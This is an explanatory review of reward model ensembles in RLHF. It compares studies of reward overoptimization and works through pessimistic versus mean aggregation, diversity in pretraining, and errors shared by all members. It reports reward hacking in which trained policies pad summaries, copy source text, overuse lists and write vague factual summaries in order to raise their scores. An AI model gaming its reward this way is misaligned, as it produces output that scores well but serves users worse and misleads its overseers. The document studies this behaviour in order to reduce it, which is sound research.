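Dai and colleagues also trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model. The policy trained on a single reward model beat the starting policy in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. The policy trained on the ensemble's minimum reward won 53.2% and 51.8%. Pessimism largely prevented the decline, but the resulting policy was barely better than the starting one. The researchers' own method reached 61.5%, so larger improvements were possible.

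The variance-penalized objective has since become a standard baseline. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared it with a method that needs only one reward model, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on summarization and AlpacaFarm instructions. For each prompt, their training algorithm scores a group of responses and makes those above the group's average more likely. They ask how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response to the other side of that average. If A is the response's score minus the average and d is the distance of its features from the group's average features, the answer is

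Δ = |A| / d

The method multiplies the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. For example, if two responses both score 0.5 above the average, but one has d = 1 and the other d = 5, then Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With ε = 0.05, the first keeps 90% of its influence and the second keeps 50%. Ono and colleagues report that this method had the highest win rate under the gold model in most settings, ahead of the variance-penalized ensemble. Caution can therefore be useful without several reward models.

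### Retraining the reward model

Coste and colleagues trained their reward models once, before optimization began, and asked whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep collecting new preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied this question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using the same gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies based on Pythia models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They ran most configurations with eight seeds.

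The ensemble consisted of the reward models from successive rounds, so its members differed in their training data as well as their seeds. With the smaller proxies, averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using the latest reward model alone. Taking the mean or the minimum of the scores benefited more from larger proxies than other approaches did, and by the fourth round both came close to the best method, which was to train a single reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds.

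The comparison isn't a direct test of the 2023 ensembles. A reward model from the first round was trained only on responses from the starting policy, so its score for a fourth-round response may be inaccurate. Taking the minimum makes that score the reward whenever it is the lowest. Five members trained on the pooled data with different seeds would be closer to the original design.

Retraining itself made a large difference. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth-round policies stayed above zero at high divergences. Wolf and colleagues still found slight overoptimization after four rounds with every design, and most methods improved little after the third round.

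## What happened with human preferences and separately pretrained reward models?

In the simulated experiments, a gold model supplied the labels, and every ensemble member started from the same pretrained network. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human judgments and pretrained some of the members separately. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, and separate pretraining improved them further. But even ensembles with separately pretrained members didn't prevent several kinds of reward hacking.

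### The design

The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

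Separately pretrained reward models allowed a comparison between two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a finetune ensemble, the members share one pretrained network and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. In a pretrain ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported negative results with reward ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the shared pretrained model caused them, so the comparison also tested their explanation.

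There were three tasks:

- Summaries of Reddit posts, with reward models trained on human comparisons of summaries.
- Helpful dialogue, with reward models trained on human comparisons of an assistant's replies.
- Factual summaries of news articles, with reward models trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and up to 32 for replies. For PPO, they trained a separate policy at each of several KL penalties.

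Two language models judged the results. The first was T5-XXL, a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same data as the ensemble members. It predicted the human choice in 79.5% of held-out summary comparisons, against an average of 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. On dialogue it was only slightly more accurate than the models it was checking, at 71.5% against 69.2%. The second was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not seen the reward training data. The researchers prompted it to compare each response with one from the starting policy, sampled eight verdicts for each order of presentation, and took the majority.

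People therefore supplied the preferences in this study but didn't judge the final responses.

### Equal accuracy, different winners

The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, yet they often chose different responses. This table shows how often two of them picked the same response out of 16:

| Reward model size | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
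|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best response more than half the time in every case. They still agreed far more often than the roughly 6% expected by chance.

Reward models that shared a pretrained network agreed less with each other at larger sizes. Different fine-tuning seeds seem to create more variety in larger models, so separate pretraining added less extra variety as size increased, although it still added some at 3 billion parameters.

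Part of the apparent improvement from selecting summaries with a reward model is specific to that model. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points above an average summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run put the gain at 1.96 points, and models from different runs put it at 1.68. Scoring with separately pretrained models therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain, and scoring with models from the same run removed less than half as much. Even 1.68 may be too high, because all these models learned from the same human comparisons.

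PPO made the reward models disagree more about how to rank summaries as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries for each prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Models from different pretraining runs agreed least.

### Results for the ensembles

With best-of-n, ensembles that averaged their members' scores had these win rates against the starting policy, according to T5-XXL:

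| Task and reward model size | Average single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

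Pretrain ensembles ranked first in every row. On summaries with the largest reward models, they reduced the share of prompts where the trained policy lost to the starting policy from 14.7% to 10.0%. The finetune ensemble achieved a little under half of that reduction.

A developer could also use the same computation for one larger reward model instead of an ensemble. Five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, roughly matched a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and did slightly better on dialogue. But five 220-million-parameter models scored 72.1% on summaries, against 79.2% for a single 770-million-parameter model, so combining very small reward models apparently can't make up for what they lack.

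How the reward models were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum generally did worse. With the largest pretrain ensemble on summaries, the win rates were 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. The cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small.

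Overoptimization appeared under PPO, which moved the policies much further from their starting point. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for summaries as the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, where a falling score is a sign of overoptimization.

| Reward model size | Average single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
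| 770 million | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

Separate pretraining helped most clearly in the middle row, where the pretrain ensemble kept improving while the single models and the finetune ensemble got worse. With the smallest reward models, all three got worse, but the pretrain ensemble declined least. Results for dialogue were similar. With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the finetune ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretrain ensemble.

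At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same on summaries, at 2.36 and 2.37. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and this result gives little reason to do it at that size. The best-of-n results and PaLM 2's judgments are more favorable to separate pretraining. PaLM 2 rated pretrain ensembles significantly higher than the alternatives on best-of-64 summaries. With PPO, pretrain ensembles had equal or better win rates and kept the policy closer to its starting point. On best-of-32 dialogue, the differences between ensembles were not significant, though single reward models were significantly worse.

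On the factual summaries, ensembles did only slightly better than single models, and pretraining the members separately made little difference. The researchers suspect that all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### The reward hacks that survived

To find out what the policies had learned, the researchers examined how the text had changed during PPO. They compared policies trained on a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models with policies trained on each member alone.

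In the dialogue task, lists became more common after PPO. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected responses. After PPO, roughly half of the answers were lists, both for the ensemble's policy and for the policies trained on three of its five members. The annotators' choices showed no general preference for lists, so the reward models had generalized in a way that the labels did not support.

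Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length when PPO optimized against the ensemble. The preferred summaries in the human data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, but far shorter than PPO's. PPO's summaries also had more text copied from the original post, and the longest copied stretch roughly doubled. The preferred summaries in the data had only slightly more copying than the rejected ones, and training greatly amplified this difference.

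The factual summaries changed in the opposite direction, becoming shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. This makes sense as a way to earn the reward, since a summary of a fraud case that leaves out the defendants' ages can't get them wrong. It can be consistent with the article while giving the reader less information.

Each separate policy was trained on one ensemble member, so it could gain reward only by raising that member's score. All five policies wrote longer Reddit summaries, so all five members must have given higher scores to length or something closely tied to it. The same reasoning applies to the short, vague factual summaries. Averaging the scores could not remove these tendencies because every member rewarded them.

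The evidence on lists is weaker. Only three of the five members led their policies to about 50%, and the researchers tracked these features while combining the members' scores with the mean. Taking the minimum might have limited lists if one of the other two members scored them low enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have.

A longer summary or a list isn't always worse. No humans rated the final responses, so these measurements show how far the policies drifted from anything in the preference data, but not how much worse a reader would find the result. PaLM 2's verdicts provide some evidence on this. Under PPO, the policies' win rates in its judgments fell as they moved away from the starting point, and it revealed more reward hacking than T5-XXL did.

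Among the 770-million-parameter reward models, the pretrain ensemble using the mean with a penalty of 0.01 received the highest T5-XXL score on summaries, 2.04, even though the summaries in this setting doubled in length and copied more. T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble and probably also favored long summaries, which may explain why it missed some of the damage.

Training the evaluator on different comparisons may not be enough either. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy changed. But both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data, so the gap between the scores may understate the reward hacking.

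*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a later experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers also grew longer when written scoring criteria replaced a reward model trained on preferences. Criteria for whether something was present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt satisfied more of them. Criteria for whether something was absent showed no such link with length. Since answers grow longer even without preference training, changing the pretraining seed is unlikely to prevent it.

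### Why the two founding studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
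|---|---|---|
| Labels | A gold model's choices, with 25% reversed in some runs | Human comparisons, and labels for whether one text follows from another |
| What differs between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Final judge | The gold model that made the labels | A larger model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 |
| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| PPO | Usually 3,000 steps, with KL tracked during the run | 20,000 steps at each KL penalty |

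Differences in ensemble diversity can't explain why Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. Their ensembles were more varied, which should have reduced reward hacking, but they still found hacks. A harsh evaluator can't explain it either, because the T5-XXL scores declined even though that model was probably too lenient.

The labels are a better explanation. Random label reversals give the ensemble members no common mistake to learn, but human comparisons contain regularities that every member can learn, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Coste and colleagues also could not have detected an unwarranted preference for lists if their gold model shared it.

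The amount of optimization probably matters too. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during a run as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not have earned all the reward available at that distance, so they trained roughly to convergence at each penalty and compared the final policies. Their learning rate was also five times as high, although differences in models and training code make steps hard to compare between the two studies.

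Training may converge to a policy that still falls well short of the best possible one. For a safety task and a summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward any method could reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO stayed substantially below it. A better training algorithm could find errors that neither of the 2023 studies exposed.

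The two studies hardly conflict on best-of-n. Choosing among 64 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 for the 12,500 responses used by Coste and colleagues, so Eisenstein and colleagues didn't optimize hard enough to test the earlier claim. The studies disagree about PPO, although Coste and colleagues also saw gold scores decline when they removed the KL penalty. Both studies support using an ensemble instead of a single reward model, but the stronger claim that overoptimization practically disappears did not hold for human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of separate pretraining, but neither study compared simulated with human labels while holding everything else fixed, so how much the labels contributed is a matter of judgment. The labels and the extent of PPO training seem the most likely causes of the disagreement.

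### Reward models from different families

Separate T5 runs share an architecture and a source of text. Reward models built on language models from different developers can differ in both, so they might make a more varied ensemble.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that differences from pretraining can survive identical preference training. They trained reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same data and settings, then used them to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about love and relationships.

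In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even after that many, reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma. These differences give an ensemble useful variety, but more preference data can reduce them. They are also systematic, so they won't simply cancel out as random errors would. For example, an ensemble with four Llama-based members and one Gemma-based member would lean toward the values of the Llama models.

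Models from different families can still make the same mistake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four recent and one older. On school math problems, the older model favored long correct answers, while several of the newer ones penalized length, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected it. Opposite biases like these could offset each other in an ensemble.

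The results were less encouraging when the researchers tested expressed doubt by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five reward models significantly preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer with the added doubt. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of these five models would favor overconfident answers under any of the usual combination rules.

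Ensemble members from different sources can also differ in quality. In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on reasoning tasks with a method that learns which of several existing reward models to use for each batch of prompts. The method beat the best single reward model by 1.45 percentage points and an ensemble of the models' scores by 2.67, so the ensemble did about 1.2 points worse than its best member. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weakness of such ensembles to noisy and conflicting scores from models poorly suited to a task.

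This is consistent with the T5 results, which compared ensembles with the average single model. The T5 members were almost equally accurate, so finding the best one would have helped little. The choice matters more with reward models taken from a public leaderboard, and a developer may not know in advance which model suits a new task.

Mixed ensembles can also help. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models based on Qwen and on InternVL, a family that handles images as well as text. Adding a text-only Qwen model raised average accuracy on text comparisons from 80.7% to 82.7%. The new member also had different training data, so the gain may not come from its architecture. Accuracy on fixed comparisons also poorly predicts what happens under optimization, as the results with T5 models showed.

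Pessimistic optimization makes it harder to choose the ensemble's members. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains a policy to improve on a reference policy even according to the least favorable reward model in a set. A set that is too small may contain no good approximation of the true reward, but if the set is too varied, some member will score almost any change as worse, and the policy will stay close to the reference. The paper therefore recommends the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation. It is hard to know when a set contains one, since five separately pretrained models were not enough to stop summaries from doubling in length.

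## Do the gains come from pessimism or from averaging?

A pessimistic ensemble may beat a single reward model just because it combines several scores, which partly cancels the errors that members don't share. Only a gain over the mean of the same members' scores is evidence that pessimism helps.

### What averaging can explain

Suppose true rewards and members' errors are all independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the system picks the best of 16 responses. Averaging five members cuts the error variance to a fifth. The choice of rule then has these effects:

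| Score used to choose | Average true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.25 |
| Minimum of five | about 1.47 |
| m − s, five members | about 1.55 |
| Mean of five | 1.61 |
| The true reward itself | 1.77 |

Taking the minimum of five reward models' scores easily beats using a single model, even though pessimism only hurts here. The minimum depends on all five scores, so it varies less than one model's score. A paper that compares a pessimistic ensemble only with single models therefore can't show that pessimism helped.

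In this example, every response has errors of the same typical size, so disagreement doesn't show which responses the mean overrates. Pessimism can help when the sizes differ because, as with the optimizer's curse, a high score with a larger likely error should be reduced more, which the plain mean doesn't do.

Pessimism beats averaging only if disagreement identifies overrated responses well enough to make up for the noise it adds. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the variance of a language model judge's scores was higher for a wrong verdict than for a right one only about 60% of the time, or 64% when the prompt included explicit criteria, where chance would give 50%. Combining scores still raised accuracy, and the paper attributes the success of the techniques that worked to lower variance rather than better judgment. However, it tested fixed responses,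 and disagreement may be more informative about responses that optimization has produced.

### Comparisons that keep the members the same

The experiments described so far mostly suggest that the gains come from averaging. In Coste and colleagues' simulated experiments, the mean did almost as well as the variance penalty in best-of-n but worse in PPO with noisy labels. With human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in best-of-n between the mean and a mildly cautious lower bound.

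Afrin and Shihab compared the rules more directly. A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 candidate solutions to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. Five judges scored every candidate. The researchers formed all 31 possible ensembles, from single judges to the full five, so that the effect of ensemble size would not depend on which judges they added. They reserved 120 problems for the final test.

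With all five judges available and 32 candidates per problem, the six rules chose a correct solution this often:

| Rule | Share correct | Problems out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.075 | 9 |
| CARE, which models influences the judges share | 0.092 | 11 |
| Plain mean | 0.100 | 12 |
| Minimum | 0.108 | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 0.108 | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 0.108 | 13 |

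The pessimistic rules beat the mean by one problem. The 95% interval for a difference of this size runs from −0.017 to 0.042, so the data are compatible with no difference, a small loss or a useful gain.

The test was also weak because the generator solved only 3% of the items. Picking candidates at random would have given about four correct answers, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct candidate. At this success rate, distinguishing a difference of 0.008 from zero would take roughly 1,500 problems.

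The benefit of using several judges was clearer. Five judges beat single judges by 0.028, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.058. They also reduced how much the winning score overstated the response's quality. The minimum and the disagreement penalty did worse than the mean on this measure, as the calculation for errors of equal size predicts.

Disagreement may still be useful in training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with two language models scoring its answers against written criteria. Training on the judges' mean score gave 0.307 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while training on each judge alone gave 0.296 and 0.338. When the researchers excluded the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

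This is a gain over the mean with the same judges, but the method is abstention rather than pessimism. A disputed response received the average reward of the other responses to its prompt, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it, whereas taking the minimum score would have discouraged it. The difference matters when one judge correctly gives a dangerous answer a low score, because abstention discards that score and the minimum would have kept it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

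Their tests of other thresholds make the size of the gain uncertain. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the model trained on the plain mean scored 0.314. Excluding 2% of responses lowered the score to 0.273, excluding 5% raised it to 0.330, and excluding 14% lowered it to 0.251, below the untrained model's 0.266. There is no obvious reason why excluding 2% would hurt if excluding 5% helps. Variation between training runs could explain the pattern, but the reported intervals don't include it because they cover only the choice of questions.

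*EvoLM* compared rules for combining five judges, and a reward that penalized disagreement produced the best trained policies, with an average benchmark score of 67.7%. But that reward also used a measure of agreement designed for votes, which avoids the mismatched scales that had hurt score averaging, so either change could explain the improvement over the mean. Adding judges did not improve the training signal over a single judge.

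Averaging therefore better explains most of the gains in best-of-n. The evidence that pessimism adds a further benefit is stronger in PPO, but it comes from a few settings.

### What too much caution costs

Adding members to the ensemble makes the mean more accurate but lowers the minimum, especially for responses the members disagree on. Suppose response A has a true reward of 1 and response B has 2. The members' errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for A and 1 for B.

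| Members | Average minimum for A | Average minimum for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

With ten members, A has the higher average minimum even though B is a full point better.

A single member's score can also keep a user from seeing a good answer, even if the other four members of a five-member ensemble correctly ranked it first. If each member independently scores a good answer too low 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five members and 40% with ten.

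Reward models are likely to disagree about responses unlike those in their training data. These responses include new exploits as well as real improvements that the starting policy rarely produced, and a disagreement penalty lowers the scores of both. The developer can choose a smaller penalty to lower the scores of improvements less, but this also lowers the scores of exploits less.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) shows that results can depend strongly on that choice. Its reward model estimates a distribution of scores, and PPO subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. With a multiplier of zero, the method performed roughly like an ordinary reward model. A multiplier of 10 gave the best results, but at 50 the policy failed to explore or learn a stable strategy.

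Several forms of caution can also add up. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to score the policy low relative to a reference policy while still fitting the preference data. In its theoretical analysis, adding a KL penalty makes this method too pessimistic and slows learning. Pessimistic ensembles are usually used with a KL penalty too, so developers need to tune the two together.

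A worst-case objective can even do worse than ordinary PPO. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the true rewards for a prompt to differ from the proxy rewards by a total of δ across all responses. A policy's worst-case value is then

average proxy reward − δ · (largest probability of any one response)

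The deduction doesn't depend on which response is most probable, so the objective favors spreading probability even over responses with poor scores. Wang and colleagues instead minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward available under the same possible reward function.

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 2, 1.8 and 0, and δ is 4. The policy with the best worst-case value picks the three responses equally often. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret picks the third response only about 2% of the time and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two. Both policies hedge, but only the second makes much use of the proxy's low score for the third response.

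In experiments by Wang and colleagues, optimizing worst-case value reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.43 for the regret method. They built their set of reward functions around one reward model and allowed errors on any response. That set includes many more reward functions than an ensemble of five, so taking the minimum over an ensemble need not lower gold reward as much.

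### Mixing the nominal and worst-case rewards

Yan and colleagues designed their mixed objective, which puts weight w on the nominal reward, to limit the performance lost to caution. They argue that improving the worst case usually lowers performance under the nominal model, but that a policy can do reasonably well on both if it fully maximizes neither.

Their reward model has five outputs on a shared network, each trained on a random fifth of the preference data, and the most confident output supplies the nominal reward. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO at six values of w and tested it on 16 benchmarks. These are the averages for the 15 benchmarks that report accuracy, on which the starting model scored 62.8%:

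| Weight on the nominal reward, w | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal reward only) | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.6 | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| 0.4 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 0 (worst case only) | 63.1% | 64.0% |

Mixing gave faster early progress than the worst case alone, but the difference had nearly disappeared by 800 steps. These results support including the worst case more clearly than they support mixing. All the differences are small, and the tables have no error bars.

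The comparison with w = 1 can't separate pessimism from averaging, because w = 1 uses one output at a time. Yan and colleagues also trained on the mean of all five outputs. They report that w = 0.6 did better than the mean on most of the benchmarks that PPO noticeably affected, and that performance under the mean tended to decline after 800 steps. This is evidence for pessimism, since both methods used the same outputs. But the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they barely test whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model when answering ordinary requests.

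Two other tests in the paper are less informative on this question. In one, training on the minimum beat training on the maximum on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Yan and colleagues explain that a prompt often has many good responses, so overlooking one does less harm than pursuing a bad one. The result shows that optimism is risky, but not that pessimism is needed, because a neutral rule such as the mean also avoids optimism.

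The other test replaced the rewards with random numbers. After 200 steps, performance declined most with a single random reward, less with the minimum of several, and least with a constant reward. Yan and colleagues conclude that the minimum stabilizes training by narrowing the range of rewards. Averaging would narrow the range more. For five independent normal scores with standard deviation 1, the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67 and the mean has one of 0.45.

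### A conservative policy before optimization

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference data without a separate reward model. They used three values of DPO's coefficient β, which controls how close the policy stays to a reference model. Then they optimized each version against three smaller reward models while checking its answers on GSM8K.

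Sahoo and colleagues divided the proxy reward and the true accuracy each by the size of its starting value, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over training. The totals were 31.1 for β = 0.310, 43.0 for β = 1.000 and 145.8 for β = 2.379. They interpret this as more hacking after more conservative training.

The experiment provides little evidence about pessimistic ensembles, because the later optimization maximized the plain mean of the three reward models in every condition. The same β also set the strength of the KL penalty during that stage, so the design can't isolate the effect of conservative initial training.

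The measure is doubtful. The difference was negative for most of training, meaning the proxy ratio was below the accuracy ratio. At the lowest β, it reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, since the formula would then divide later accuracy by a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. Any correct answer would make the difference hugely negative, and the total ignores negative values. The low total at the lowest β may therefore reflect the arithmetic rather than less hacking.

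The proposed explanation also lacks support. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes responses less varied, but the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at about 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix has entropy rising with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to establish. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but there were only three conditions and no error bars, and three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

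### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

Researchers could settle the question by training one ensemble, putting its members' scores on a common scale, and changing only the aggregation rule. They would test each rule with the same starting policy, the same prompts and several training seeds. They would choose the penalty strength on separate prompts and judge the final responses by exact answers or human ratings, not by a model trained on the same preferences. Afrin and Shihab list a comparison of the mean and minimum with the same data and budget among the controls for a larger training study, but they have not run it.

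A cautious rule often narrows the range of rewards, so the same KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. A developer could get that effect with the plain mean and a stronger KL penalty. The experiment should therefore compare the rules at equal KL divergence, and again after tuning the KL penalty for each rule. Some runs should use a weak KL penalty, because Hahami and colleagues expect the mean to be nearly optimal when the penalty is strong.

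A further control would shuffle the disagreement penalties among the responses to each prompt. This keeps the penalties' sizes but breaks their connection to the responses that caused them. If the real penalties beat both the shuffled ones and the plain mean, the disagreement must have carried useful information about the responses.

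## Why do errors shared by all members limit the protection?

An ensemble can remove only the errors on which its members differ. To see why, split the score that member j gives a response y into three parts:

rⱼ(y) = r(y) + c(y) + uⱼ(y)

Here r is the true reward. The shared error c is the average error over all the members that the same training procedure could produce, and the private error uⱼ is the difference between member j's error and that average. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the scores for C suggest a shared error of about 2.4 and private errors of at most about 0.2.

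The shared error does harm only when it is larger for some responses than for others, since an equal shift leaves the choice unchanged.

### What each rule does to a shared error

Suppose all members raise their scores for a response by the same amount. The mean, the median and the minimum rise by that amount. The differences between the members stay the same, so the standard deviation and the variance don't change, and both penalized scores also rise by the full amount. Every rule therefore passes r + c through whole and acts only on the private errors. The last column shows how far each rule lowers a score on average when five members have independent, normal private errors with standard deviation τ:

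| Rule | Combined score | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r + c + mean of the uⱼ | 0 |
| Median | r + c + median of the uⱼ | 0 |
| Minimum | r + c + lowest uⱼ | 1.16τ |
| m − s | r + c + mean of the uⱼ − their standard deviation | 0.84τ |
| m − 0.5s² | r + c + mean of the uⱼ − half their variance | 0.4τ² |

If the weights add up to one, any weighted average of the members' scores also contains the shared error c in full. This includes the weights an imaginary adversary would choose, so the soft minimum contains c too. Taking the minimum over each policy's average scores, rather than over the scores of each response, doesn't remove c either, because the lowest average score is E[r + c] plus the lowest average private error.

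If τ is the same for every response, each rule lowers all expected scores by the same amount, so the responses are still ranked by r + c in expectation. For example, if an honest response has a true reward of 1 and no shared error, and a padded one has a true reward of 0 and a shared error of 2, their expected minimums at τ = 0.5 are 0.42 and 1.42. The padded response scores one point higher, as it would under the mean.

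Pessimism can reverse this order only if the members also disagree more about the padded response. If the rule takes the minimum of five members, the padded response's private standard deviation would have to exceed the honest response's by more than 0.86. A pessimistic rule can therefore guard against a shared error indirectly, when private disagreement happens to be larger where the shared error is larger, but the rule does not ensure this.

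Disagreement can even point the wrong way when a developer compares ensembles. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the shared and private errors are independent, K members have

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

average disagreement, measured as variance = Var(u) · (K − 1)/K

Suppose two ensembles each have five members, all with an error variance of 1. In the first, 0.9 of that variance is shared, so the average disagreement is only 0.08, but the mean error has a variance of 0.92. In the second, 0.1 is shared, so the disagreement is 0.72 and the mean error has a variance of 0.28. Judged by disagreement, the first ensemble appears nine times as certain as the second, although its mean error has more than three times the variance.

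### How many members an ensemble is worth

Let every member's error have variance σ² across the responses to a prompt, and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The mean error ē is the sum of K errors divided by K. Its variance adds up K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, each covariance averaging ρσ²:

Var(ē) = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²(1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K)

K independent members would give σ²/K. The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

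K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household provide less information than ten in separate households. At ρ = 0.5, five reward models provide only as much information as 1.67 independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 10 members | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
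| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

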